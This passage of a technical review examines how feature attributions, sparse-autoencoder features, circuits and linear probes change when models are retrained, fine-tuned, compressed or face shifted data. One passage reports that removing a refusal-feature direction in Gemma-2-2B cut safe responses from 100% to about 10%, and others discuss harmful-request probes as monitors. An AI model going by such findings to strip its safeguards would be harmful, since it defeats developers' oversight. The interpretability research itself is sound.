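Raising the weight decay γ from 0.001 to 0.01 cut gradient movement by a factor of 50, but the share of matching saliency lists rose only from 18% to 30%. Going from no weight decay to γ = 0.001 halved the movement and barely changed the share. The smoothest softplus network had the highest saliency agreement, at 39%, although its gradients moved 25 times as far as those of the network with heavy weight decay.

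Heavy weight decay therefore makes the lists somewhat more stable, but most of the fall in gradient distance probably comes from smaller gradients. The evidence that lower curvature limits drift is stronger, because it improved the agreement scores while shrinking the distance much less. Even so, the top-three list changed for most test records under all three explainers in the table. Dividing the gradient distance by the length of the original gradient would more directly separate changes in the gradient's pattern from changes in its size.

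### Noise from LIME and SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP add their own sampling noise, and *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this matters for any claim about their stability. In *The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020), changing only the random seed changed LIME's explanation of one image classification.

Meyer and colleagues did not measure sampling noise separately from changes in the model, which they could have done by running each explainer twice on the old model. They attribute LIME's lower stability "mostly" to the number of samples it used. If they are right, much of its apparent drift comes from the explainer. For the same WHO setting, LIME's top-three CDC is 0.35 in the main paper and 0.52 in the supplement, and Kernel SHAP's SSA is 0.13 in one and 0.21 in the other. They explained only 100 test inputs with these methods,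 which adds to the uncertainty.

In their preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) ran this kind of check on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value and called a pair of features unstable if their order reversed in more than 10% of comparisons. When they ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one neural network, with a new sample of 50 reference inputs each time, 11% of the 435 pairs were unstable. With 200 reference inputs, 4% were unstable. Across 20 different networks, 87% were unstable.

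In that experiment, the models caused much more of the instability than the explainer did. The ratio may be lower for individual applicants, because averaging over many inputs cancels some of the sampling noise. It may also be different for LIME, which the experiment did not test.

### What the added noise represents

Gaussian noise is a convenient shift because researchers can increase it in steps. On HELOC, saliency agreement began to fall sharply once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.1. But noise has no direction, so it resembles added measurement error more than a rise in wages or a recession that makes borrowers with a given record less likely to repay.

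The shift is also very small. For a feature with a standard deviation of 1, noise of 0.1 leaves a correlation of 0.995 between the original and altered values. In a linear regression with independent features of this kind, the noise would shrink every coefficient by about 1% and leave their ranking unchanged. Yet almost no HELOC applicant kept the same five saliency features. If the features were on a similar scale, most of this disagreement probably comes from the networks' sensitivity to small disturbances in training, rather than from anything they learned about a changed population. Starting from the same weights does not prevent this, because small differences can grow during training.

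The shift in the WHO data is real but diluted, because the new training set still includes all the old years. Adding later years also makes the training set larger, which could change the attributions by itself. A control model trained on a random sample of records from all years, the same size as the old set, would help separate the effect of the shift from the effect of the extra data.

Such controls matter because changing the training records alone can reorder features. Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed of XGBoost and trained 50 models on different random 80% samples of the breast cancer data. The order of 45 feature pairs was unstable, although every sample came from the same population. When they instead fixed the data and varied the seed, with XGBoost sampling rows at random, 67 pairs were unstable.

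Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test geographic shifts or corrections to the data, and that all their datasets are tabular. Their results are good evidence that small disturbances can change explanations without much effect on accuracy, but weaker evidence of how far a real change in borrowers would move the explanations of a lender's model.

### Other training choices

Meyer and colleagues also varied the training settings on HELOC. A higher learning rate, which means larger steps in the weights, made gradients less stable after retraining, as did smaller batches and longer training of the old model. They attribute this to the old and new models starting from the same weights and then following different paths, which can move further apart when training takes more steps or larger ones.

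The new model's explanations were most similar to the old model's after about 20 passes through the data, whether the old model had trained for 20 passes or 60. In the 60-pass case, further training made them less similar. A lender could preserve explanations by stopping training early, but the model might not have finished learning. Reducing the learning rate quickly has the same drawback, and in one setting it halted training after about 20 passes.

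Some of these choices affect stability between model versions differently from robustness, where the model stays fixed and the input changes. Smaller weights and a smoother activation function can help with both, since *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that they make gradients more robust in a single-layer model. The same learning rate may not help with both. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) argues that a sufficiently large learning rate steers training towards functions with less curvature, whose attributions are harder to disturb by altering the input. A lender that raised the learning rate for this reason could make its explanations less stable from one version to the next.

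### Tree-based models

The theory relies on gradients, so it does not cover decision trees. In preliminary experiments on HELOC with added noise, reported in the supplement, Meyer and colleagues tested whether simpler tree-based models have more stable LIME and SHAP explanations.

Shallower decision trees had more stable explanations, as long as the noise was small. Explanations of random forests, which average many trees, were generally much more stable than those of single trees. With SHAP, deeper forests usually had less stable explanations, except that their CDC scores improved. With LIME, explanations were less stable for forests of depth 5 than for deeper ones. For XGBoost, a stronger penalty on large values made SHAP explanations more stable, but LIME showed no clear pattern. Adding noise to the training data sometimes appeared to make LIME's explanations more stable, possibly because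 LIME is itself random.

The result of a single experiment was too noisy, so Meyer and colleagues did not repeat these tests on the WHO dataset. The study therefore gives a lender that uses boosted trees no evidence about a real shift.

### Repeated updates

There appears to be no direct replication of these experiments. In the closest extension, Caraker and colleagues retrained a model for 50 rounds instead of updating it once, using synthetic data with correlated features and adding 5% noise in each round. The rank correlation with the original feature ranking fell to 0.65 by round 10, 0.34 by round 20 and 0.18 by round 31, then recovered to 0.42 by round 50. They attribute the recovery to the noise levelling off.

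If drift accumulates in this way, comparing each version only with the one before it could miss a large change since the first. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the fall came from the changing data, because it had no parallel series of models retrained without added noise. Its features had a correlation of 0.9, and in another of the preprint's synthetic experiments, features with that correlation swapped places in 48% of comparisons between XGBoost models with different seeds.

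## What does fine-tuning do to explanations of language and image models?

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so developers usually update one by fine-tuning, pruning or otherwise adapting the existing version. The new version keeps most of what the old one learned, so the old explanations might still apply. There is less evidence on whether attributions do than there is for tabular models, and most of it comes from small networks. Research on larger models has focused on explaining their internal workings.

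### Attributions during fine-tuning

For the preprint *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Sahil Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs (passes through the training data). In one task (SST-2), the models classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the other (QNLI), they decided whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. After each epoch, Dhayalkar computed an attribution for each token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying its gradient by its input value, taking the absolute value and scaling the results to sum to 1 within each text. The drift score Dₜ is 1 minus the rank correlation between these attributions and the previous epoch's, averaged over the same 500 texts.

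The stabilisation point is the first epoch t at which the average of Dₜ and Dₜ₊₁ is no higher than the run's median drift score. It was epoch 3 in every run, with three seeds for each model and task. Accuracy at that epoch was 0.2 to 1 percentage points below its peak. Dhayalkar concludes that attributions settle early, no later than accuracy does.

But the rule gives epoch 3 for any five-epoch run in which drift keeps falling. Such a run has four drift scores, D₂ to D₅, whose median is the average of D₃ and D₄. The window that starts at epoch 3 has the same average, so it always just meets the threshold, while the average for the window before it is always too high. Scores of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 give epoch 3, and so do 0.80, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77, although the attributions in the second run have barely begun to settle. If drift kept falling over nine epochs, the rule would give epoch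 5. The drift curves do fall early in training, which is better evidence for Dhayalkar's conclusion than the stabilisation point.

The second experiment planted a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Dhayalkar put an artificial token that matched the label in front of about 80% of the training texts and left the validation texts clean. The stabilisation point was again epoch 3 in every run, so it did not reveal the shortcut. The share of all attribution that fell on the artificial token did reveal it, and peaked near epoch 3. However, a developer can compute that share only if they already know which token is the shortcut.

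Accuracy was lower with the shortcut in all four pairs of runs, so Dhayalkar is only partly right to describe the shortcut as hidden by accuracy. DistilBERT's peak accuracy on QNLI was 88.9% without the shortcut and 84.6% with it, and the other three pairs showed drops of 1.3 to 2.6 points. But a developer who had only the run with the shortcut would have seen nothing wrong with 84.6%.

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) covers a larger model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, and a longer training process. It collects cases in which an early checkpoint, or saved version, of the model failed to follow instructions, and computes attributions for the same cases at later checkpoints. These include eight from supervised fine-tuning on example answers, one from after training on preferences between answers, and three from reinforcement learning. The largest changes came between steps 1,000 and 2,000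 of supervised fine-tuning, with another notable change between steps 8,000 and 10,000.

The researchers see this as evidence that training corrects failures by shifting attributions. However, they chose the cases because the model failed on them at step 1,000, so its behaviour was more likely to change soon afterwards on these cases than on typical prompts. A random sample might show a smaller early shift.

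### Attributions in compressed networks

Compression makes a network small enough to run on a device such as a health monitor. Pruning removes weights or whole channels, and distillation trains a smaller network to reproduce a larger one's outputs. Both methods are meant to preserve predictions, but they don't control how the network arrives at them.

*Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2020) was an early study of how compression affects attributions. The researchers compressed VGG16, an image classifier, and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map of the image by weighting each channel of a late layer by its average gradient, adding up the weighted channels and keeping the positive part. For images that the network classified correctly, the researchers checked whether the map's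 highest point lay on the object.

In the original network, the heat map's highest point was on the object in 80% of these images. This fell to 67% after distillation to an eighth as many channels per layer, and to about 75% after either kind of pruning. A compressed network could therefore give the right label while its heat map peaked on the background. The three other explanation methods that Park and colleagues tried also showed a decline.

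Compression can destroy a model's explanations of individual images "even with matched performance", as Park and colleagues say, but it also made their networks less accurate overall. On a 100-point measure of classification quality, the original scored 91.8, the pruned networks 87.4 and 83.8, and the smallest distilled network 76.9. The distilled networks also started from random weights, whereas the original had first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images. The lack of pretraining may have contributed as much to their poor heat maps as their size did.

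### Training that preserves attributions

Weight decay and smoother activation functions limit drift indirectly. Park and colleagues instead added the drift itself to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + β Σⱼ ‖ Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − M′ⱼ/‖M′ⱼ‖ ‖.

Here Mⱼ is the compressed network's attribution map at layer j, M′ⱼ is the original network's map for the same image, and β sets the weight given to drift. Dividing each map by its length makes the term depend only on the pattern, so a network cannot reduce it just by shrinking its gradients. If the original map is (3, 4) and the compressed network's map is (4, 3), the scaled maps are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the term is about 0.28.

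The table shows results for a version that randomly drops some channels from the maps during training.

| Compressed network | Classification score, without term | Peak on object, without term | Classification score, with term | Peak on object, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled to one eighth of the channels | 76.9 | 67.3% | 80.9 | 79.1% |
| Individual weights pruned | 87.4 | 75.4% | 90.0 | 79.3% |
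| Whole channels pruned | 83.8 | 75.3% | 89.1 | 81.1% |

The term brought the heat maps' score almost back to the original's 80.2% and also improved classification. In the smallest distilled network, it raised the average cosine similarity between new and old maps from 0.56 to 0.84, where 1 means the same pattern.

Park and colleagues checked the distilled network with three explainers that the loss term did not use, because training on Grad-CAM maps could in principle teach a network to match only those maps. One of the three was Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer. Its peak was on the object in 53% of images without the term and 64% with it, compared with 65% for the original network. Results from the other two explainers also improved, so the term seems to have changed more than the Grad-CAM maps.

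In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks and tends to get worse at the earlier ones. A common remedy is replay, which keeps a few old examples and mixes them into later training. In *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020) stored a heat map with each old image and penalised the sum of absolute differences between the stored map and the current one. For one of their networks, a Grad-CAM map took only 196 bytes.

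Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species. The network learned 100 species first, then ten more in each of ten further tasks, from five photographs per species. With replay alone, the map's peak was on the bird in 54.0% of test images by the end, 17.4 points lower on average than just after the network had learned each task. With the added term, the peak was on the bird in 58.5%, and the average drop was 15.6 points. When they added the term to TOPIC, a more elaborate continual-learning method, the final figure rose from 72.7% to 74.2%, but the drop grew from 0.9 to 2.1 points.

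Among correct predictions, the term improved the maps but did not slow their decline. Under replay alone, the share whose map peaked on the bird fell by 11.1 points, from 80.0% just after each task to 68.9% at the end. With the term, it fell by 11.8 points, from 82.1% to 70.3%. The term also raised accuracy by 2 to 4% on one standard image collection and by 3 to 6% on another.

Both methods assume that the old attributions are worth keeping. But in Park and colleagues' original network, the attribution peak missed the object in about one in five correctly classified images, and the loss term rewards a compressed network for copying those maps too. An update that removes a shortcut should change the attributions, and some developers fine-tune a model in order to change them. If Dhayalkar fine-tuned the faulty language model on clean texts to stop it relying on the artificial token, the token's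 share of attribution should fall, and a penalty tied to the old attributions would hinder that.

A developer could apply the penalty only to inputs whose old attributions someone has checked. Ebrahimi and colleagues' method would allow this because it stores an attribution map for each image, so the developer could delete the faulty maps. Even then, attribution drift would be less informative about the new version, because training with the penalty suppresses that drift.

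### Quantised language models and adapted image generators

Quantisation, now a common way to compress language models, stores each weight with fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, and often needs no further training. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, studied its effect on explanations that a model writes about its own answers. They compared six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters with copies quantised using three techniques. They report that the quality of the explanations fell by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%. In a study with 48 participants, ratings of coherence and trustworthiness fell by up to 8.5%.

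Quantisation did not consistently improve or worsen the explanations. In one test, a model had to edit an input so that its own prediction would change. The full version of Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 64.8% of the time on a dataset of logical inferences, and all five quantised copies did slightly better. On news articles, the full version succeeded 35.4% of the time, and the copies succeeded between 31.2% and 42.0% of the time. These tests measure how good each version's explanations are, not whether two versions explain the same answer in the same way.

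The cross-attention maps inside image generators resemble attributions because they record how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. *DriftScope* (2026) compares these maps between a base generator and an adapted one, using the same prompt and the same random noise, and adds up the absolute differences over layers. It searches for words that make the total as large as possible, so a developer can find the concepts whose handling changed most without guessing them in advance. Because the search finds the worst cases, their scores do not indicate how much the maps changed for ordinary prompts. Averaging over several samples of noise removes chance differences between pictures, but not chance differences from the adaptation's training run.

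### Sparse autoencoders

Other explanations describe what happens inside a model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers it computes at some layer, as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. People interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so researchers want to know whether one built for a base model also works on a chat model fine-tuned from it.

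Kissane and colleagues tested in 2024 whether an autoencoder trained on a base model also works on its fine-tuned chat version, as Tsatsos (2026) recounts in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. They replaced the activations at one layer of the Mistral-7B chat model with an autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. An autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of it, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. On the first Gemma 2B model, however, the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

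*Gemma Scope* (2024), which accompanied a public release of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, also reports that autoencoders transfer successfully to fine-tuned models, though their reconstruction error looks worse than the loss in next-word prediction. The paper speculates that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next word. If so, an autoencoder could score well on next-word prediction while missing the features that make a chat model different.

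In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders trained on base models lost more reconstruction accuracy from the switch to chat text than from fine-tuning. They trained autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and measured the share of variance in activations that the reconstructions left unexplained. Switching from ordinary text to chats, while keeping the base model, raised this share by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2 to 3%.

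Different features could be active even when reconstruction was good. Galichin and colleagues gave base and chat models the same text and selected the tokens on which their activations differed substantially, about 13 to 17% of the total. Of the features active in either model on these tokens, only 10 to 50% were active in both. Each autoencoder used 100 features at a time, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

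This matters most for behaviour that fine-tuning introduces, such as refusing harmful requests. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues ranked features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. Only five features were in the top 64 for both the base model and the chat model. They then combined each list into a single direction in the chat model's activations and removed that direction while the model answered harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's list, but only to about 70% with the base model's. So although the dictionary still worked after fine-tuning, the base model's list of features that respond to harmful requests did not carry over well. Some of the gap may come from the layout of the prompts, which differed because the base model has no chat format.

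Researchers already rely on this kind of transfer at large scale. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the GPT-4o base model and used it to analyse conversations with later versions of the model. Galichin and colleagues' results suggest that researchers doing such work should check the interpretation of each important feature on the version they are studying, ideally by changing the feature and observing the output.

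Another approach is to train one dictionary, called a crosscoder, on both versions. It gives each feature one direction in the base model's activations and another in the chat model's. If the base direction is close to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes how this appearance can be false. The training penalty that keeps features sparse also increases with the length of both directions, so the crosscoder may drop the base direction and represent the same concept in the base model through a combination of other features. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the supposedly new feature helps to reconstruct the base model's activations, which would mean that the concept was there before fine-tuning.

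Pruning appears to leave autoencoders usable too. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half of the weights in the main layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. Autoencoders trained on the original models still reconstructed the pruned models' activations, though usually somewhat less well than autoencoders trained on the pruned models. But on one measure of how well the model's output was preserved, an original autoencoder scored 0.85 and the new one scored 0.82. An autoencoder trained on the pruned model should do at least as well as the original, so the new one may have had too little training to be a demanding benchmark.

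### Circuits

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that together carry out one task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit that keeps track of objects in Llama-7B. The model reads sentences that place objects in seven labelled boxes, then has to say what a given box contains. The researchers found a set of 72 attention heads, which move information between tokens, that could do the task alone. They tested this by replacing the output of each head outside this set with its average and measuring how much accuracy remained.

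They then tested the same 72 heads, without adjustment, in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, old circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
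| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero, so the old circuit clearly still works. But the two arithmetic models improved by 0.16, while the old circuit improved by only 0.07 in one and 0.06 in the other. The circuit therefore accounts for most of these models' performance but less than half of their improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again from scratch in the arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones.

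The heads also kept their roles, identifying the right object by its position in the text in all four models. Llama-7B became more accurate when given activations from the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism, though only for one simple task that the base model could already partly do. Refusal may be different, as Tsatsos cites work by Nguyen and colleagues in which the refusal mechanism depended on the post-training method, and some methods produced a distinct mechanism.

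### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of an input, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model, and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on a stronger model's outputs. The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with similarly worded harmless ones, such as killing a person and killing a Python process.

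Tsatsos also measured the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, which rotated by 17° to 35° between the base models and their successors. Yet the probes' AUC (the probability that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one) changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

Geometry explains part of this. A probe measures activations along a single axis. If the direction separating the two groups of prompts rotates away from that axis by an angle θ, the gap along the axis shrinks to cos θ of its original size, which is still 82% at 35°. In the distilled models, rotation alone would have left 82 to 86% of the gap, but the probes kept 88 to 98%. Directions for 38 unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts under distillation, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. A large internal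 change is therefore poor evidence that a probe has stopped working.

The probes may also transfer well because they partly detect alarming language, which does not change with the model. On the prompts from other sources, they flagged 29 to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but were benign. On XSTest they beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, but on the other prompts the margin was as small as 0.03. A probe that works equally well on the new version can still make the same mistakes as before. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so a stable AUC does not guarantee that an alarm threshold chosen for the old version will produce the same rate of false alarms on the new one.

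*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a probe for such changes. It describes each input by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, instead of reading the activations directly. If fine-tuning rotates all the activations together, these similarities stay the same. The researchers kept their probes unchanged while fine-tuning Qwen models on examples of refusals, and found that probes with a shared, global set of anchors degraded less than standard ones. Local anchors did not give the same protection.

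## What do attributions show when the data shift and the model does not?

A lender may leave a model unchanged for years while the people who apply for loans change. The lender sees each new application immediately but learns much later whether the borrower repays, and until then it cannot measure the model's accuracy on new applicants. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) focuses on this stage, when a model has made predictions but there are no outcomes to check them against.

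The lender can still compare the model's attributions on old and new applicants to measure explanation shift. This requires no outcomes and avoids retraining noise, since there is only one model.

### How the detector works

Mougan and colleagues turn the comparison into a classification problem:

1. Compute SHAP values for old applicants whose records the lender kept out of training.
2. Compute SHAP values for the new applicants with the same model.
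3. Train a second classifier, the detector, to tell from the attributions alone whether an applicant is old or new.
4. Measure the detector's AUC on attributions it has not seen.

The old applicants must come from outside the training set, because a model can fit its training records so closely that their attributions differ from those of any other data. In their 2023 preprint, Mougan and colleagues take an AUC of about 0.5 to mean no shift, since the detector then ranks a new applicant above an old one about half the time, as it would by guessing. If the detector is a logistic regression, its coefficients indicate which features' attributions changed.

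How far the AUC rises above 0.5 depends on the detector as well as the data. Mougan and colleagues tried 42 combinations of model and detector on one shift in census data, and the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.625. A lender therefore needs its own baseline, which it can get by running the detector on two samples of old applicants. A logistic regression detector responds mainly to changes in average attributions, so it can miss a shift that widens their spread but leaves the averages the same.

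### Unused features and swapped ranges

Lenders could more simply compare the inputs themselves, or the model's predictions. Mougan and colleagues give examples in which each of these goes wrong.

A test for shifts in the input data can raise a false alarm. In one simulation, the outcome depended on two features, and the researchers shifted a third, irrelevant one by a standard deviation. The input test reported a change, but the distributions of predictions and SHAP values stayed the same. A feature that never affects the output has a SHAP value of zero, however much its distribution shifts.

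A test on a model's predictions can miss a real change in the data. Suppose a model adds two features, x₁ and x₂. In the old data, x₁ is uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ is uniform between 1 and 2. In the new data, they swap ranges. The distribution of the sum does not change: it is a triangle that runs from 1 to 3 and peaks at 2. (The preprint describes it as uniform on 0 to 3 and the published version as uniform on 1 to 3, but the example works as long as the distribution stays the same.) With the old data as the reference, the SHAP values are x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 1.5, so the average attribution of x₁ rises from 0 to 1 and that of x₂ falls from 0 to −1. For a lender, this would mean that the rejection rate stayed the same while the usual reason for rejection changed from income to credit history.

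This example works only if the model extrapolates. A tree-based model trained on the old ranges treats any x₁ above 1, and any x₂ below 1, as if it were about 1. It would predict about 2 for almost every new input, and a test on predictions would detect the shift. Mougan and colleagues say their simulations use boosted trees but report no change in predictions here, so they presumably used a linear model for this one.

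### Features that become correlated

In another simulation, Mougan and colleagues made two features correlated without changing the distribution of either one. They drew 50,000 old inputs with independent standard normal features and 50,000 new inputs in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. They trained boosted trees to predict the product x₁x₂ and compared the old and new data with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

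| Compared distributions | p-value |
|---|---|
| Input x₁ | 0.33 |
| Input x₂ | 0.60 |
| SHAP values of x₁ | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| SHAP values of x₂ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

The p-values are tiny partly because the samples are large. Working back from the first p-value gives a maximum gap of only about 8 percentage points between the old and new distributions of SHAP values.

The SHAP values changed because the model multiplies the features. If each feature averages zero and the two are independent, knowing one does not change the expected product, so each feature is assigned half of it, x₁x₂/2. Introducing a correlation of 0.2 raises the average of x₁x₂ from 0 to 0.2 and each average attribution from 0 to 0.1. The predictions shift as well, so a test on predictions could also have caught this change. SHAP values had an advantage only over the tests that looked at one input at a time.

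Mougan and colleagues also claim that the result holds for a linear model, but there it depends on whether SHAP fills in unknown features from the reference data at large (interventional values) or in keeping with the known ones (conditional values). Take the earlier risk score 2x₁ + x₂ with standardised features. The interventional attribution of x₁ is 2x₁ whatever the correlation, so its distribution does not change. At a correlation of 0.2, the conditional attribution is

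φ₁ = 2x₁ + 0.1(x₁ − 2x₂) = 2.1x₁ − 0.2x₂.

Its standard deviation is 2.07 instead of 2, and its average is still zero, so a logistic regression detector would miss the change even with conditional values.

The conditional values change only if the explainer estimates the new correlation from the new applicants. If the lender keeps the old applicants as the reference, the explainer still treats the features as independent and returns 2x₁. In the swapped-range example, keeping the old reference reveals the shift, while updating it would centre both sets of attributions on zero again and hide the shift. The choice of reference data therefore determines which shifts the lender can see in the attributions.

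Conditional values also weaken the protection against false alarms. If the model used only the credit shortfall, with a weight of 2, and income had a correlation of 0.5 with that shortfall, income would still receive an attribution of 0.5x₂. A fall in incomes would then change the attributions without changing any decisions.

Mougan and colleagues compared the two variants on census data, using linear models for both the prediction and the detector. The AUCs agreed to at least five decimal places. This is limited evidence that the choice of variant doesn't matter, because for a linear model both kinds of SHAP value are weighted sums of the same inputs, and a logistic regression can usually separate the groups equally well with either. The detector's coefficients also barely differed, although the variants should give different SHAP values when features are correlated, so the two runs may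 have used practically the same values.

### How the detector compares with simpler tests

Two further experiments show how well different measures track a gradual shift. In the first, Mougan and colleagues used the target x₁x₂ + x₃ and raised the correlation between x₁ and x₂ in steps. In the second, they trained an income model on White respondents and gradually added people from a racial group missing from the training data. The model did not use race as an input. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the size of the shift for boosted trees.

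| Measure | Rising correlation | Growing new group |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift detector | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Wasserstein distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Classifier trained on predictions | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifier trained on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Ranking of features (nDCG) | 0.52 | 0.81 |

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance the old values must move to become the new ones. It needs only the predictions, and it did almost as well as the detector in the first experiment and equally well in the second. The KS test on inputs failed in the first experiment because no single input's distribution changed, but it did as well as any other measure in the second. The nDCG score does not detect changes that leave the ranking of features intact.

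These correlations are high when a measure rises in a straight line as the shift grows, but they do not show how small a shift the measure can detect or how often it raises a false alarm. The detector's clearest advantage is that it performed well in both experiments and also points to particular features, which a test on predictions cannot do.

The size of the explanation shift also depends on what the model has learned. Mougan and colleagues compared how decision trees of different depths responded to the same new group in the data. Explanations barely changed for trees with one or two levels of splits, but shifted more as the trees got deeper.

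### Census data from California and elsewhere

For a more realistic test, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on 2014 census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then applied the model to 2018 data from California, five other states and Puerto Rico, and used a logistic regression as the detector. The baseline was held-out 2014 data from California.

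California in 2018 was closest to the baseline and Puerto Rico furthest. The paper plots these AUCs without listing them, but a separate run with a linear income model gives 0.736 for Puerto Rico. In that run, the detector ranked a random Puerto Rican resident above a random Californian about 74% of the time, using only their attributions.

To find the features responsible, the researchers trained the detector on 1,000 resampled datasets for each place and measured how much its coefficients differed from those for 2014 California. A larger number in the table means a larger difference.

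| Feature | Puerto Rico | Kansas | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 0.81 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.014 |
| Occupation | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Age | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| Race | 0.072 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.015 |

The attributions show that the income model uses place of birth, so the difference in birthplaces between Puerto Rico and California affects its predictions. A test on inputs would also have found this unsurprising difference, but would not have shown that the model uses it. Knowing this gives an engineer a useful lead, because a model trained in California may have seen few people born in Puerto Rico and learned little about how birthplace relates to their income.

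But an engineer cannot use the detector to determine whether the predictions are wrong. Mougan and colleagues do not compare the detector's AUC with the income model's accuracy in each place. Also, only the California comparison separates time from geography, since every other comparison changes both the year and the place.

### Shifts the detector cannot see

Without outcomes, the detector cannot find concept drift, which on its own leaves a fixed model's attributions unchanged. The detector's AUC can therefore stay at 0.5 while the model becomes much less accurate. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot predict a loss of accuracy.

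The detector can also raise an alarm when the model is still accurate. In the swapped-range example, the outcome is the sum of the features plus noise in both the old and the new data. A model that adds the features is therefore as accurate as before, although its attributions have changed so much that a detector could separate the old data from the new perfectly. A high AUC is a reason to look for outcomes, perhaps by following up a sample of the new cases.

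Once the outcomes for new data are known, attributions can help to identify concept drift. In one simulation, Mougan and colleagues changed the target from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂² and trained a second model on the new outcomes. Because the two features were interchangeable, the distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions stayed the same, but the SHAP values changed. Since this method compares two models, a lender would have to check that the difference is larger than the variation from retraining alone.

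### Fidelity on shifted data

The detector also depends on the explainer working as well on new data as on old. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) warn that attributions computed on drifted data may be unreliable, because explainers can be sensitive to shifts and small perturbations. Some of the evidence they cite comes from images that Ghorbani and colleagues deliberately altered, rather than from ordinary drift.

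When the data shift, interventional SHAP can evaluate the model on inputs that belong to neither the old population nor the new one. In the swapped-range example, a new input might be (1.5, 0.5). To find the contribution of x₁, the explainer combines x₁ = 1.5 with values of x₂ from the old data, such as 1.5, which produces the input (1.5, 1.5). A linear model still gives a sensible output there, but a neural network might return almost anything, and the attribution would then depend on how the model treats inputs that no applicant has.

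A lender can test for this without outcome data. For both old and new applicants, it can replace the highest-scoring features, as in the fidelity test described earlier, and measure how much more the output changes than when it replaces random features. If this difference is smaller for the new applicants, some of the explanation shift may come from the explainer. Unrealistic replacement values would distort the test in the same way they distort SHAP.

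### Estimating which shifts hurt performance

Decker and colleagues instead developed a method, Explanatory Performance Estimation, to identify which changes in the inputs make the model less accurate. It first matches new cases with old ones by optimal transport, the kind of closest pairing that Meyer and colleagues used to compare datasets, and gives each new case the known outcome of its match. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the estimated change in the model's loss among the features.

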